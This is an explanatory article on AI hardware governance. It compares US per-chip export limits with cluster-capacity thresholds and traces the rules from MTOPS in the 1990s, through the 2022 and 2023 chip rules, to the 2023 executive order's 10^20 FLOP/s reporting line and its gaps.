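# Cluster-capacity thresholds in AI governance as an alternative to limits on single chips

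## How single-chip limits work and what a cluster limit changes

A cluster-capacity threshold is a rule on AI hardware that applies when the combined computing power of many chips exceeds a set level. Depending on the rule, the total may be counted per data center, per customer or per country. The more familiar per-device limit applies to each chip model separately, so only models above a set performance need a license for export to certain countries. The United States has relied mainly on per-device limits for AI chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, sets these limits chiefly with China in mind.

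Governments turn to hardware because data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control when anyone can copy them at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that set computing power apart. Large AI projects need too many chips and too much electricity to hide easily, a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, a few companies dominate key steps of production, and computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. The last property holds well for one chip, but whether it holds for ten thousand depends on what the regulator decides to add up and how.

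### Reading a chip's data sheet

AI models do arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures the total work done, for example in training a model, while FLOP/s measures how many operations hardware can do in one second. Manufacturers usually write FLOP/s as "FLOPS" with a prefix. A teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion operations per second, a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a thousand teraFLOPS, and an exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS.

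A chip's speed depends on the format of the numbers it processes. FP16 uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. BF16, which is listed beside FP16 on most data sheets, also uses 16 bits but divides them differently between range and precision. Shorter formats are less precise, but the chip can process more numbers per second because the multiplication circuits are smaller and there is less data to move.

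Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often quote a sparse rating, which is the speed when half the numbers in one input are zeros placed where the chip can skip them. The dense rating assumes that the chip does every multiplication. For the H100, the data-center chip that became the industry's usual yardstick, NVIDIA lists an FP16 speed of 1,979 TFLOPS with an asterisk. NVIDIA (2024), a data sheet with rounder figures, explains that this rating assumes sparsity and that the speed without it is half as high, so the dense rating is about 989 TFLOPS.

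US export controls fold format and speed into one score, total processing performance or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that introduced the score, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the peak number, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate steps. Each of these steps multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. By industry convention one step counts as two operations, hence the 2, which means that 2 × MacTOPS is just the TFLOPS figure from the data sheet. If a chip contains several processing units, their scores add up. For the H100 the sum is

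989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,830.

Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* does the same calculation for the H200, a later Nvidia chip with more memory and the same arithmetic speed, and gets 15,832. A reader who missed the asterisk would get twice that.

The 2023 rule specifies dense ratings for this reason. It also requires the highest score that any format yields, at the highest speed the manufacturer advertises. The choice of format doesn't affect the H100's score, since FP8 runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, but it does affect the scores of newer chips. NVIDIA rates its current chip, Rubin, at 4,000 dense TFLOPS in FP16, 17,500 in FP8 and 35,000 in FP4. Multiplying each speed by the format's bit length gives 64,000, 140,000 and 140,000, so Rubin's TPP is 140,000. Analysts often express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the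 same capacity. One Rubin equals nearly nine H100s by TPP, but four by FP16 speed alone.

### The chip limits of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its first limit on AI chips on October 7, 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporters needed a license to send a chip to China only if it met two thresholds. The chip's speed times its bit length, the forerunner of TPP, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a digest of the rule by the law firm ArentFox. Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the A100, narrowly met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second.

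The data-transfer test affected clusters indirectly, because chips that exchange results slowly are hard to combine into a large machine. Sastry and colleagues later listed physical limits on chip-to-chip networking as one way a government might enforce a cap on computing power. But the test was easy to design around. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, an H100 with a similar cut. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of about 15,830, more than three times the performance threshold, yet needed no license.

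Within a year BIS had concluded that chips outside its limit could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. The October 2023 rule dropped the data-transfer test, so a TPP of at least 4,800 was enough by itself to require a license. The rule also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters (counting only the parts made with advanced manufacturing processes). A data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needed a license if its density was at least 5.92. A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship those chips to China if they notified BIS and it did not object during a 25-day review.

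BIS wrote that the density threshold is meant to stop buyers from simply purchasing a larger number of smaller chips that together would be as powerful as the restricted ones. If a designer cut an H100, which measures 814 square millimeters, into four equal chips, each would score about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, but would still need a license because its density would be about 19. If the designer cut the H100 into ten equal chips instead, each would score 1,583. That is below the rule's lowest performance threshold, so the chips would not need a license whatever their density.

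Nvidia built the H20, a chip the same size as the H100 but with most of its computing power removed. At 296 dense TFLOPS in FP8, the H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and a density of 2.9, under the 3.2 threshold. Because BIS no longer tested data transfer speed, the H20 could keep the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. On paper, seven H20s match the computing power of one H100, and their links are fast enough for them to work together.

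The rule still restricts buyers, since a buyer limited to chips with 15% of the H100's score needs seven of them in place of one H100, which adds expense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still sorts chips by TPP in a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which also adds a test of memory bandwidth. In May, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a license requirement dating from November 2023 still applied to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, even if the buying entity is located elsewhere.

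### Many weak chips against a few strong ones

A per-device limit cannot control how many chips a developer uses. Developers of large models split the work over thousands of chips, each of which handles a share of the model or of the data, and the chips exchange results after every step. If the links between chips are fast enough to keep them busy, their total computing power is roughly the sum of what each chip provides, so a developer with weaker chips can make up the difference by connecting more of them.

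Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, makes up for weaker chips at the level of the whole system, according to 陶 (2026), *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, an article for the Chinese technology site IT168. The article puts Chinese chips as much as eight to ten years behind Nvidia's on some measures. Electrical links of the kind Nvidia uses degrade beyond about a meter, which limits a tightly connected group of chips to roughly one rack. Huawei connects its cabinets with optical fiber instead. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, it showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a machine of 1,024 chips. *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) describes the machine as a row of 20 black cabinets covering almost half an exhibition wall. Sixteen of the cabinets held the processors.

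The table compares those sixteen cabinets with one Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which is now in full production. The Huawei column shows Huawei's published ratings for a single 64-chip cabinet, multiplied by sixteen.

| | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 (one rack) | Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD (16 compute cabinets) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 1,024 |
| FP16 speed | 288 PFLOPS | 498 PFLOPS |
| FP8 speed | 1,260 PFLOPS | 941 PFLOPS |
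| FP4 speed | 2,520 PFLOPS | 1,826 PFLOPS |
| TPP of one chip | 140,000 | about 7,800 |
| Aggregate TPP | about 10.1 million | about 8.0 million |

Nvidia's chip scores 18 times higher than Huawei's, but the two companies' full systems are in the same range, and which one is ahead depends on the number format. The comparison is uncertain because Nvidia marks its ratings here as dense, while Huawei does not state whether its ratings are dense or sparse. If they are sparse, Huawei's dense figures would be half as high, and its lead in FP16 would disappear. All of these ratings are also peak speeds, which no real workload reaches.

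The comparison shows what engineering can do, not how a company avoided a US limit, because Huawei sells its own chips. At a TPP of about 7,800 each, those chips would be well over the 2023 limit anyway. The H20 did fit under that limit, but it would take about 4,260 of them to match the Nvidia rack's aggregate TPP.

TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported in September that the Atlas 950 generation had entered commercial use, and that Huawei said more than 1,000 systems of the previous generation had been deployed. Those earlier systems also made up for weaker chips by using more of them. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System*, Huawei credited its 384-chip machine with 300 PFLOPS of dense BF16 computing, double that of the 72-chip Nvidia rack of that period.

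The trade requires more electricity and floor space. A Huawei cabinet draws about 100 kilowatts, so sixteen draw about 1.6 megawatts. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt facility, which works out at 180 kilowatts for a rack's worth. The full-size Atlas 950 has 128 compute cabinets, fills about 1,000 square meters and delivers roughly 8 exaFLOPS in FP8, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026). Peddie (2025), in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*, compares its 16 exaFLOPS of FP4 in 160 cabinets, including networking, with 18 exaFLOPS in five Nvidia racks. This slightly overstates Nvidia's advantage, because the 18 exaFLOPS figure uses the racks' sparse rating. On dense ratings, matching the Atlas 950 would take seven racks.

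More chips also mean more breakdowns. 陶 cites Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, in which a cluster of 16,000 chips was interrupted 419 times in 54 days.

A limit on single chips makes a given amount of computing power more expensive and harder to run, and increases the electricity it uses, but does not cap the amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that export controls in general rest on the assumption that restricted buyers cannot reach equivalent capacity by combining weaker chips, yet contain nothing to prevent it.

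### Capacity is a rate, training compute is a total

Some laws already look past the single chip, but to a different quantity. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the developer of any general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. That is a threshold on training compute, a total for one model. A cluster-capacity threshold, such as the line of 10^20 FLOP/s in the 2023 US executive order on AI, concerns a rate that hardware could reach. Time connects the two:

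training compute = peak rate × share of the peak actually achieved × training time

At its FP16 speed of 2.88 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the Nvidia rack would need about 400 days to perform 10^25 operations if it ran at peak the whole time. At a more realistic 40% of peak, it would need close to three years, and a hundred such racks would need ten days. Almost any cluster can therefore cross a training threshold if its owner runs it long enough, while a huge cluster used to answer chatbot queries may never cross one.

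A capacity threshold applies to whoever owns or runs the hardware, before any training takes place and whatever the machines are doing, while a training threshold applies to the developer. The developer knows the total only from planning the run or keeping a tally as it proceeds, and regulators have mostly had to trust these figures. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical means of verifying the training compute that developers report.

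### What a cluster rule has to settle

The per-device limit still has a major practical advantage because an exporter can classify a chip once, at the point of sale, from its data sheet. BIS wrote the TPP formula after companies complained that there were several ways to calculate the 2022 score, and two exporters using the same data sheet should now get the same result. The seller needs to know the chip's destination and buyer, but the score does not depend on what else the buyer owns and will not change after delivery.

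A cluster's capacity can change after delivery. In comments on the 2022 rule, one company warned BIS that the operator of a computer just below a performance line could quietly upgrade it later with parts from another supplier, and that a one-time statement from the customer would then provide little assurance. Calculating the total is simple. US license applicants already report an aggregate TPP for each item they export by summing the scores of the individual chips, as the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile instruct. It is harder to decide which chips belong in the sum and to find out whether they are there.

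Anyone who writes a cluster rule has to answer four questions that either don't arise under a chip rule or are settled by default. One is which unit to use, because the choice can change which systems the rule covers. In the table, the Nvidia rack comes to about 637 H100-equivalents by TPP and the Huawei cabinets to 503, but by FP16 speed the Nvidia rack comes to only 291 while Huawei's figure stays at 503. Of these two systems, a limit of 600 H100-equivalents by TPP would cover only Nvidia's, and a limit of 400 by FP16 speed would cover only Huawei's.

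A cluster limit must also define where a cluster ends, while the boundary for a chip limit is the edge of the chip. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. That concept is sensible but very hard to write into a regulation. A rule might instead define a cluster by building, network speed, corporate group or national border, but each choice gives owners a way to divide their hardware to stay under the limit. For example, Huawei sells the Atlas 950 in groups of 1,024 chips and in single cabinets of 64, and one cabinet comes to only about 31 H100-equivalents.

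The rule must also specify what happens when a cluster crosses the threshold. The consequence may be a duty to report, a license requirement, a cap on further growth or a ban. A poorly chosen threshold does modest harm if it only triggers a duty to report, but much more if it triggers a ban.

Finally, a cluster limit changes who checks compliance. The exporter and the government can both check a single chip by reading its data sheet. Checking a cluster requires someone to know how many chips are running, how they connect and who controls them, and to keep that information current as the owner adds more. That person might work for the operator, the cloud company that rents out the machines, the chip's manufacturer or a foreign inspectorate, and these differ widely in what they can see and in how far a regulator can trust them.

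## Controls on whole computers before 2023

US export rules were based on the power of whole computers three decades before they were based on scores for AI chips. In 1991 the Commerce Department began to rate computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), counting all the processors in a machine, and to require export licenses for machines above a set rating. Much of this history comes from *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, the investigative agency of the US Congress now called the Government Accountability Office.

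### MTOPS and the country tiers

A computer's rating was not a plain sum of its processors' speeds. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that later replaced MTOPS, reprints the old calculation:

rating = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP was the speed of one processor, adjusted for number length so that a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two thirds. The fastest processor's TP counted in full. The factor C discounted the TP of each other processor, because processors lose time exchanging results. If the processors shared memory, C was 75%. If each had its own memory, C started at 75%, fell in steps to 30% for processors beyond the 256th, and fell further if the links were slower than 20 megabytes per second. A machine with 256 identical processors, each with its own memory and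 links of at least that speed, scored about 130 times as much as one processor. With links of 10 megabytes per second and processors rated above 50 MTOPS, it scored about 70 times as much.

The formula counted processors with separate memories together only if specially designed hardware connected them, so it did not count together ordinary personal computers on an ordinary network.

In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers, and the AI diffusion rule revived the idea of country tiers in 2025. The table shows the rating, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), above which a computer needed a license.

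| Tier | Countries | January 1996 | August 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | No license needed | No license needed |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 | About 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | 28,000 |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya and others | Essentially prohibited | Essentially prohibited |

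The 1996 policy shifted much of the work to exporters, who now had to decide whether a customer was civilian or military. This was especially hard in China. The number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to an earlier GAO report, *Export Controls*. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that in 1997 exporters shipped several high performance computers without licenses to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping such machines to countries of concern. If the State, Defense or Energy Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license.

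The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 20,000 by mid-2000 and 28,000 in August 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes a further increase in January 2002, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 limit.

In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, but the industry expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year. The administration followed the market by setting the limit just above that level, arguing that it could not control products sold in such volumes. GAO objected that this did not settle the security question. The law required the president to address every potential military use of computers at the new level, but the August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

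### Clusters of ordinary machines

Raising the limit did not solve the more basic problem that buyers could link computers that needed no license. By 1999, engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the tier 3 limit the president set the following year. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective because they could not stop countries of concern from linking machines in this way. One of the clusters pictured in its report was at a research center in India, a tier 3 country.

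Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that linking computers into a cluster added only 10% to 30% to their cost. It also found that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, considered clusters harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would otherwise automate. Some problems also can't be split into parts that run at the same time. A limit on large single machines therefore still had some value, but much less than one would expect from its MTOPS figure.

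The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* describes a high performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of ordinary ones, but in practice the export limit applied to each machine as shipped. It did not account for empty processor slots, so an exporter could ship a computer with one processor and room for four, and the buyer could add three more. In 1998, GAO recommended that the government consider rating computers by the highest performance their owners could expand them to, but the Commerce and Defense Departments never examined that option. This rating would have accounted for empty slots, but not for buyers linking several complete machines.

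The 2000 report lists twelve ideas for repairing or replacing the controls, most of which did not address clusters. Controlling the equipment that links computers would have addressed clusters directly, but manufacturers around the world already sold that equipment cheaply. Remote monitoring of exported machines needed the buyer's cooperation and could not show what a computer was working on. Another proposal tied the limit to a rank on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers, so that the limit would rise automatically as technology improved. The limit would have become outdated more slowly, but a buyer could still have combined machines that ranked below it.

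### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006, BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), a formula the United States had agreed on with its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 40-country export-control group. APP counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the speed of each vector processor, which can apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, by 0.9 and the speed of any other processor by 0.3, then adds the results to give a score in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). The new limit of 0.75 WT allowed 2.5 teraFLOPS from non-vector processors or about 0.83 from vector processors.

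The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped trying to control clusters of ordinary parts so that it could concentrate on expensive, special-order machines. It chose a threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT) partly because Chinese clusters built from commodity parts were already on the Top500 list. The old formula had counted operations on short numbers, which according to BIS overstated the scientific capability of cheap processors by up to a factor of two. Others had suggested including the speed of memory or of the links between processors, but BIS found that these measures were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

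The APP limit also became outdated quickly. A single H100 has more than ten times the APP that the 2006 limit allowed. One company commenting on the 2022 chip limits told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the APP limit had reached 29 WT and was about to rise to 70, and asked which limit applied to exports to China. BIS answered that both could apply, because APP describes the combined performance of several chips and the newer limit applies to one. But APP doesn't count the 16-bit and shorter operations that dominate AI work, so it is a poor measure of a machine's AI performance.

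### The supercomputer definition of 2022

The October 2022 rule, best known for its chip limits, also restricted exports for whole systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined a supercomputer in the rule as a computing system with a combined theoretical peak of at least 100 petaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. *Computers* (1994), a rule by BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, had revised an earlier definition of the term.

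Before 2022, BIS had tried to restrict Chinese supercomputers by naming the organizations that ran them. In 2015, for example, it blacklisted the National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors in its Tianhe machines. The US government believed those machines were used for nuclear weapons work. A technical definition also covers machines whose owners BIS has not identified. The definition's use of 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic fits this concern with weapons simulation better than a concern with AI.

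A note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* relates the 41,600-cubic-foot envelope to racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. Each rack takes up 104 cubic feet, so the envelope holds up to 400 of them, on 6,400 square feet of floor. The envelope can include empty space between racks and extend over adjacent floors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to explaining this volume limit in October 2023, when a company asked what "closely coupled" processors meant in another note to the definition. BIS replied that supercomputers typically have thousands of processor cores working in parallel in the same location over a high-speed network, and that it did not mean to cover computers connected over long distances through the internet. Volume thus works as a stand-in for tight connection, and it is easier to measure, because judging how closely processors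 work together requires knowledge of the network and the software.

During the MTOPS debate, a Commerce Department advisory committee considered a measure based partly on the size of a computer's box. It rejected the measure because two equally capable systems in boxes of different sizes would get different scores. The 2022 definition also depends on volume, so a machine can fall outside the limit just by having its parts farther apart.

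### How many chips make a supercomputer

NVIDIA rates the H100 at 67 teraFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic. The number of chips needed to reach 200 petaFLOPS is

200,000 ÷ 67 ≈ 2,985.

In FP16, the same chips would supply about 3 exaFLOPS. Spread evenly over the 400 rack spaces, they come to fewer than eight per rack, and a single standard server holds eight. With the A100, the leading chip when BIS wrote the definition, reaching the threshold took about 10,300 chips at 19.5 teraFLOPS each, or 26 per rack. Each chip runs as fast on 64-bit numbers, using its matrix circuits, as it does on 32-bit numbers. If those matrix ratings count, the 64-bit threshold applies first, and the chip counts and FP16 total fall by half.

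Newer systems need far less room. Reaching 200 petaFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic takes 2,985 H100s, which fill 94 racks at four eight-chip servers per rack. A Vera Rubin rack holds 72 chips. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100 in 32-bit arithmetic, which understates its speed, 42 of these racks would reach 200 petaFLOPS. At 104 cubic feet per rack, those 42 racks would occupy about a tenth of the envelope.

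The capacity and volume criteria have therefore both become easier to meet, and almost any large AI cluster in one hall now fits the definition. However, the volume limit excludes a system spread over several buildings. Three buildings with 1,400 H100s each, joined by optical fiber, could work as one machine of about 280 petaFLOPS, but no single building would reach either capacity threshold, and the whole system would exceed the volume limit.

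### What the control forbids

The rule applies to suppliers and does not make it an offense to own a supercomputer. Suppliers need a license to send covered items to China if they know the items will go into a supercomputer there, or will help someone develop, produce, operate, install, maintain or repair one. The rule also covers some foreign-made items if their makers used certain American technology.

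A system threshold can cover chips that do not exceed the per-device limit. For example, an exporter who knew that a Chinese buyer would combine enough H20s into a supercomputer still needed a license.

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a presumption of denial for license applications, except those for certain buyers headquartered in the United States or allied countries. It allowed no license exceptions, even for replacement parts, so the policy was effectively a ban for most suppliers. BIS expected only five extra applications a year under this section of its regulations, which also covers chip manufacturing, compared with 1,600 under the new limits on chips and the computers containing them.

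The rule's reach depends on what the supplier knows. Replying to the company that had warned of quiet upgrades after delivery, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that exporters should evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business. It did not expect them to collect a statement from every computer user in China, and it promised to keep adding supercomputer operators to its blacklist. Relying on ordinary business information makes the rule easier to follow, but an exporter who sells small quantities to a secretive buyer may never learn that the buyer has crossed the threshold.

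Another company pointed out that Chinese users could rent time on supercomputers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS said it shared the concern and asked cloud companies for comments on further rules.

The control has kept the same definition of a supercomputer since 2022, although other parts of it have changed. By October 2023 it also applied to supercomputers in Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some license applications. On August 11, 2026, three months before the rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations still contained the original figures of 100 petaFLOPS, 200 petaFLOPS and 41,600 cubic feet.

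## The 2023 executive order's 10^20 reporting line

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI safety. One clause of section 4.2 required owners of large AI clusters to report them to the federal government, but did not limit what they could build or run. The 2022 supercomputer rule, by contrast, had restricted what suppliers could send to China. The reporting threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or 100 exaFLOPS. That is 500 times the 32-bit threshold in the 2022 rule's definition of a supercomputer, although AI training mostly uses shorter number formats.

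The order lasted less than 15 months, but BIS and the California legislature both reused its definition of a cluster. Their changes to that definition point to some of its weaknesses.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

The order, as published on GovInfo, required any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report that fact, along with each cluster's location and total computing power. Computing power here means operations per second, so owners did not have to disclose how many megawatts a site drew. They also did not have to disclose what the machines were doing.

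The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define which clusters were large enough to report and to update the definition regularly. Until the definition was issued, a cluster had to be reported if it met the order's own conditions on location, networking and computing capacity.

The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter." This boundary is looser than the supercomputer definition's 41,600 cubic feet. A data center can be many times that size, so an owner could not avoid the rule by spacing racks farther apart. But section 4.2 did not define a data center. A campus with four halls and a shared power supply might count as one data center or four, and an owner close to the line would have an incentive to count four. Two separate sites of 6 × 10^19 operations per second each would also have avoided the reporting requirement, even if their owner trained one model on both.

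The machines also had to be "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s." "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even though no cable runs from A to C. Most machines in a large cluster have no direct link to each other, so without this word an owner could have claimed to have thousands of small clusters. The speed threshold was low, since 100 Gbit/s (12.5 gigabytes per second) is about a seventieth of the speed at which an H100 can exchange data with neighboring chips. The order did not specify whether the figure applied to each cable, each machine or each chip, so a server with eight network ports could meet the threshold under one reading and miss it under another.

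The order set the capacity threshold at a "theoretical maximum" of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI." The theoretical maximum is the sum of the chips' rated speeds, so an owner can calculate it from purchase records before turning the cluster on. The phrase "for training AI" is less clear. It could exempt a cluster built to answer users' queries, or it could just specify which of a chip's many ratings to use.

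None of the order's conditions concerned memory. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that every cluster-reporting threshold enacted or proposed so far counts only computing speed. An owner can therefore hold larger models while staying under the threshold by using chips with a lot of memory for their speed, such as the 80-gigabyte A100. This gap matters mainly for thresholds of a few dozen chips, because much larger clusters have ample memory. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up two terabytes, and 100,000 H100s have about 8,000 terabytes of memory in total.

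### A duty under the Defense Production Act

The order based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President ensure American industry can meet national defense needs. BIS, which carried out this part of the order, explained the legal basis in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The act authorizes the President to require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, including to study industry's capacity to support national defense. The President had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS. BIS argued that the government needs to know how many companies are developing the most capable AI models, or have the hardware to do so, because makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models.

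With this legal basis, the administration did not need new legislation. A power to gather information supports a mild rule such as a duty to report, but a cap on cluster size or a license to build would have needed some other basis. The act also bars the government from publishing what companies submit unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. The reports could therefore inform officials, but outside researchers would not have learned from them how many large clusters existed or who owned them.

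### From a cluster to a training run

The order also required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Sastry and colleagues noted in February 2024 that no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, so that threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

The 10^20 and 10^26 lines fit together. If a cluster exactly on the capacity line achieves 40% of its theoretical peak, it reaches the training threshold in

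10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

The cluster clause thus covered sites where someone could train a reportable model in about a month.

A developer willing to train for longer could use less hardware. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10^26 operations. That estimate is on the high side, since about 38,000 would be enough if each chip's peak is taken as its dense FP16 rating. The larger cluster would peak at 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second and the smaller at 3.8 × 10^19, both well below the reporting line. Heim and colleagues accepted that the line would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models (the most advanced of their time), but they expected it to show the government which companies owned the most significant clusters.

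The gap had a more direct consequence for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Another part of section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to propose rules making these companies report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Under the interim test, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the 10^20 definition. A foreign customer could have trained the same model on a cluster with a peak of 9 × 10^19 in 32 days instead of 29, and the cloud company would not have had to report it.

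### The missing number format

The definition does not specify which number format to count operations in, so the same threshold can correspond to very different amounts of hardware. The table shows how many chips it takes to reach 10^20 operations per second, based on Nvidia's dense ratings.

| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 321,000 | no FP8 mode | no FP4 mode |
| H100 | about 101,000 | about 50,500 | no FP4 mode |
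| Rubin | 25,000 | about 5,700 | about 2,900 |

A cluster would need about 6,700 of the chips in Nvidia's GB300 systems, the generation before Rubin, to reach the order's reporting line of 10^20 operations per second, at a dense FP4 rating of 15,000 TFLOPS per chip.

When Biden signed the order, counting in FP8 instead of FP16 halved the number of chips needed to reach the reporting line. With Rubin chips, counting in FP4 instead of FP16 reduces that number by a factor of almost nine. At Nvidia's planned density of 40,000 chips per 100 megawatts, an owner counting in FP4 would have to report a site that draws 7 megawatts, while an owner counting in FP16 would not have to report until the site drew 63 megawatts.

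The order did not mention sparsity either. About 25,000 H100s reach the line at their sparse FP8 rating, a quarter of the number needed at dense FP16. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests that a cautious owner should use the highest rating on the data sheet. An owner who preferred not to report could argue that it trained its models in 16-bit formats, and that the words "for training AI" made the other ratings irrelevant.

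The close match with the training threshold also depends on the number format. The 29-day figure assumes that the developer trains in the same format the owner used to calculate the cluster's capacity. About 2,900 Rubin chips reach 10^20 operations per second in FP4, but they would take about 250 days to perform 10^26 operations if the developer trained in FP16 at 40% utilization.

BIS already had a remedy in TPP, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, which it introduced for chip exports in the same month as the order. A threshold of 1.6 billion aggregate TPP would match 10^20 operations per second in FP16. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s or 11,400 Rubin chips to reach that threshold, and its owner could not choose which number format to count in.

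### The survey and the 2024 proposal

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, large general-purpose models with potential security risks. A company that only rented out its clusters did not fit that description, although the cluster clause also applied to it.

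On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed to follow the survey with regular reports. The proposal kept the 10^20 figure but changed the wording so that owners would use ratings without sparsity and count each multiply-accumulate step as two operations. Without those instructions, two owners with identical machines could have reported figures that differed by a factor of four. BIS still did not specify a number format, so the differences in the table above would have remained.

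The proposal also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center. All machines linked at more than 300 Gbit/s would count together, apparently even if they were in different cities, though an owner might have objected that a cable between cities is not "data center networking," a phrase BIS kept in the text of the regulation. The higher network speed narrowed the rule, because a cluster linked at 200 Gbit/s met the order's definition but not the proposed one. An owner willing to accept a slower network could therefore have avoided reporting.

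Companies would notify BIS by email every quarter, and each notice would cover the next six months. A notice due on April 15 would include everything planned until October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. After a quarter with reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. This schedule addresses a weakness of the export controls, which let a buyer expand a computer after delivery without anyone having to report it.

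The questions were mainly about models. BIS listed training activities and their security, the ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the results of safety tests, and other information about safety or national security. The list did not include a cluster's location or total computing power, both of which the order had singled out, though BIS could add topics. The proposed procedure did not include inspections, even though the Defense Production Act allows them, so BIS would have had to rely largely on the figures companies supplied.

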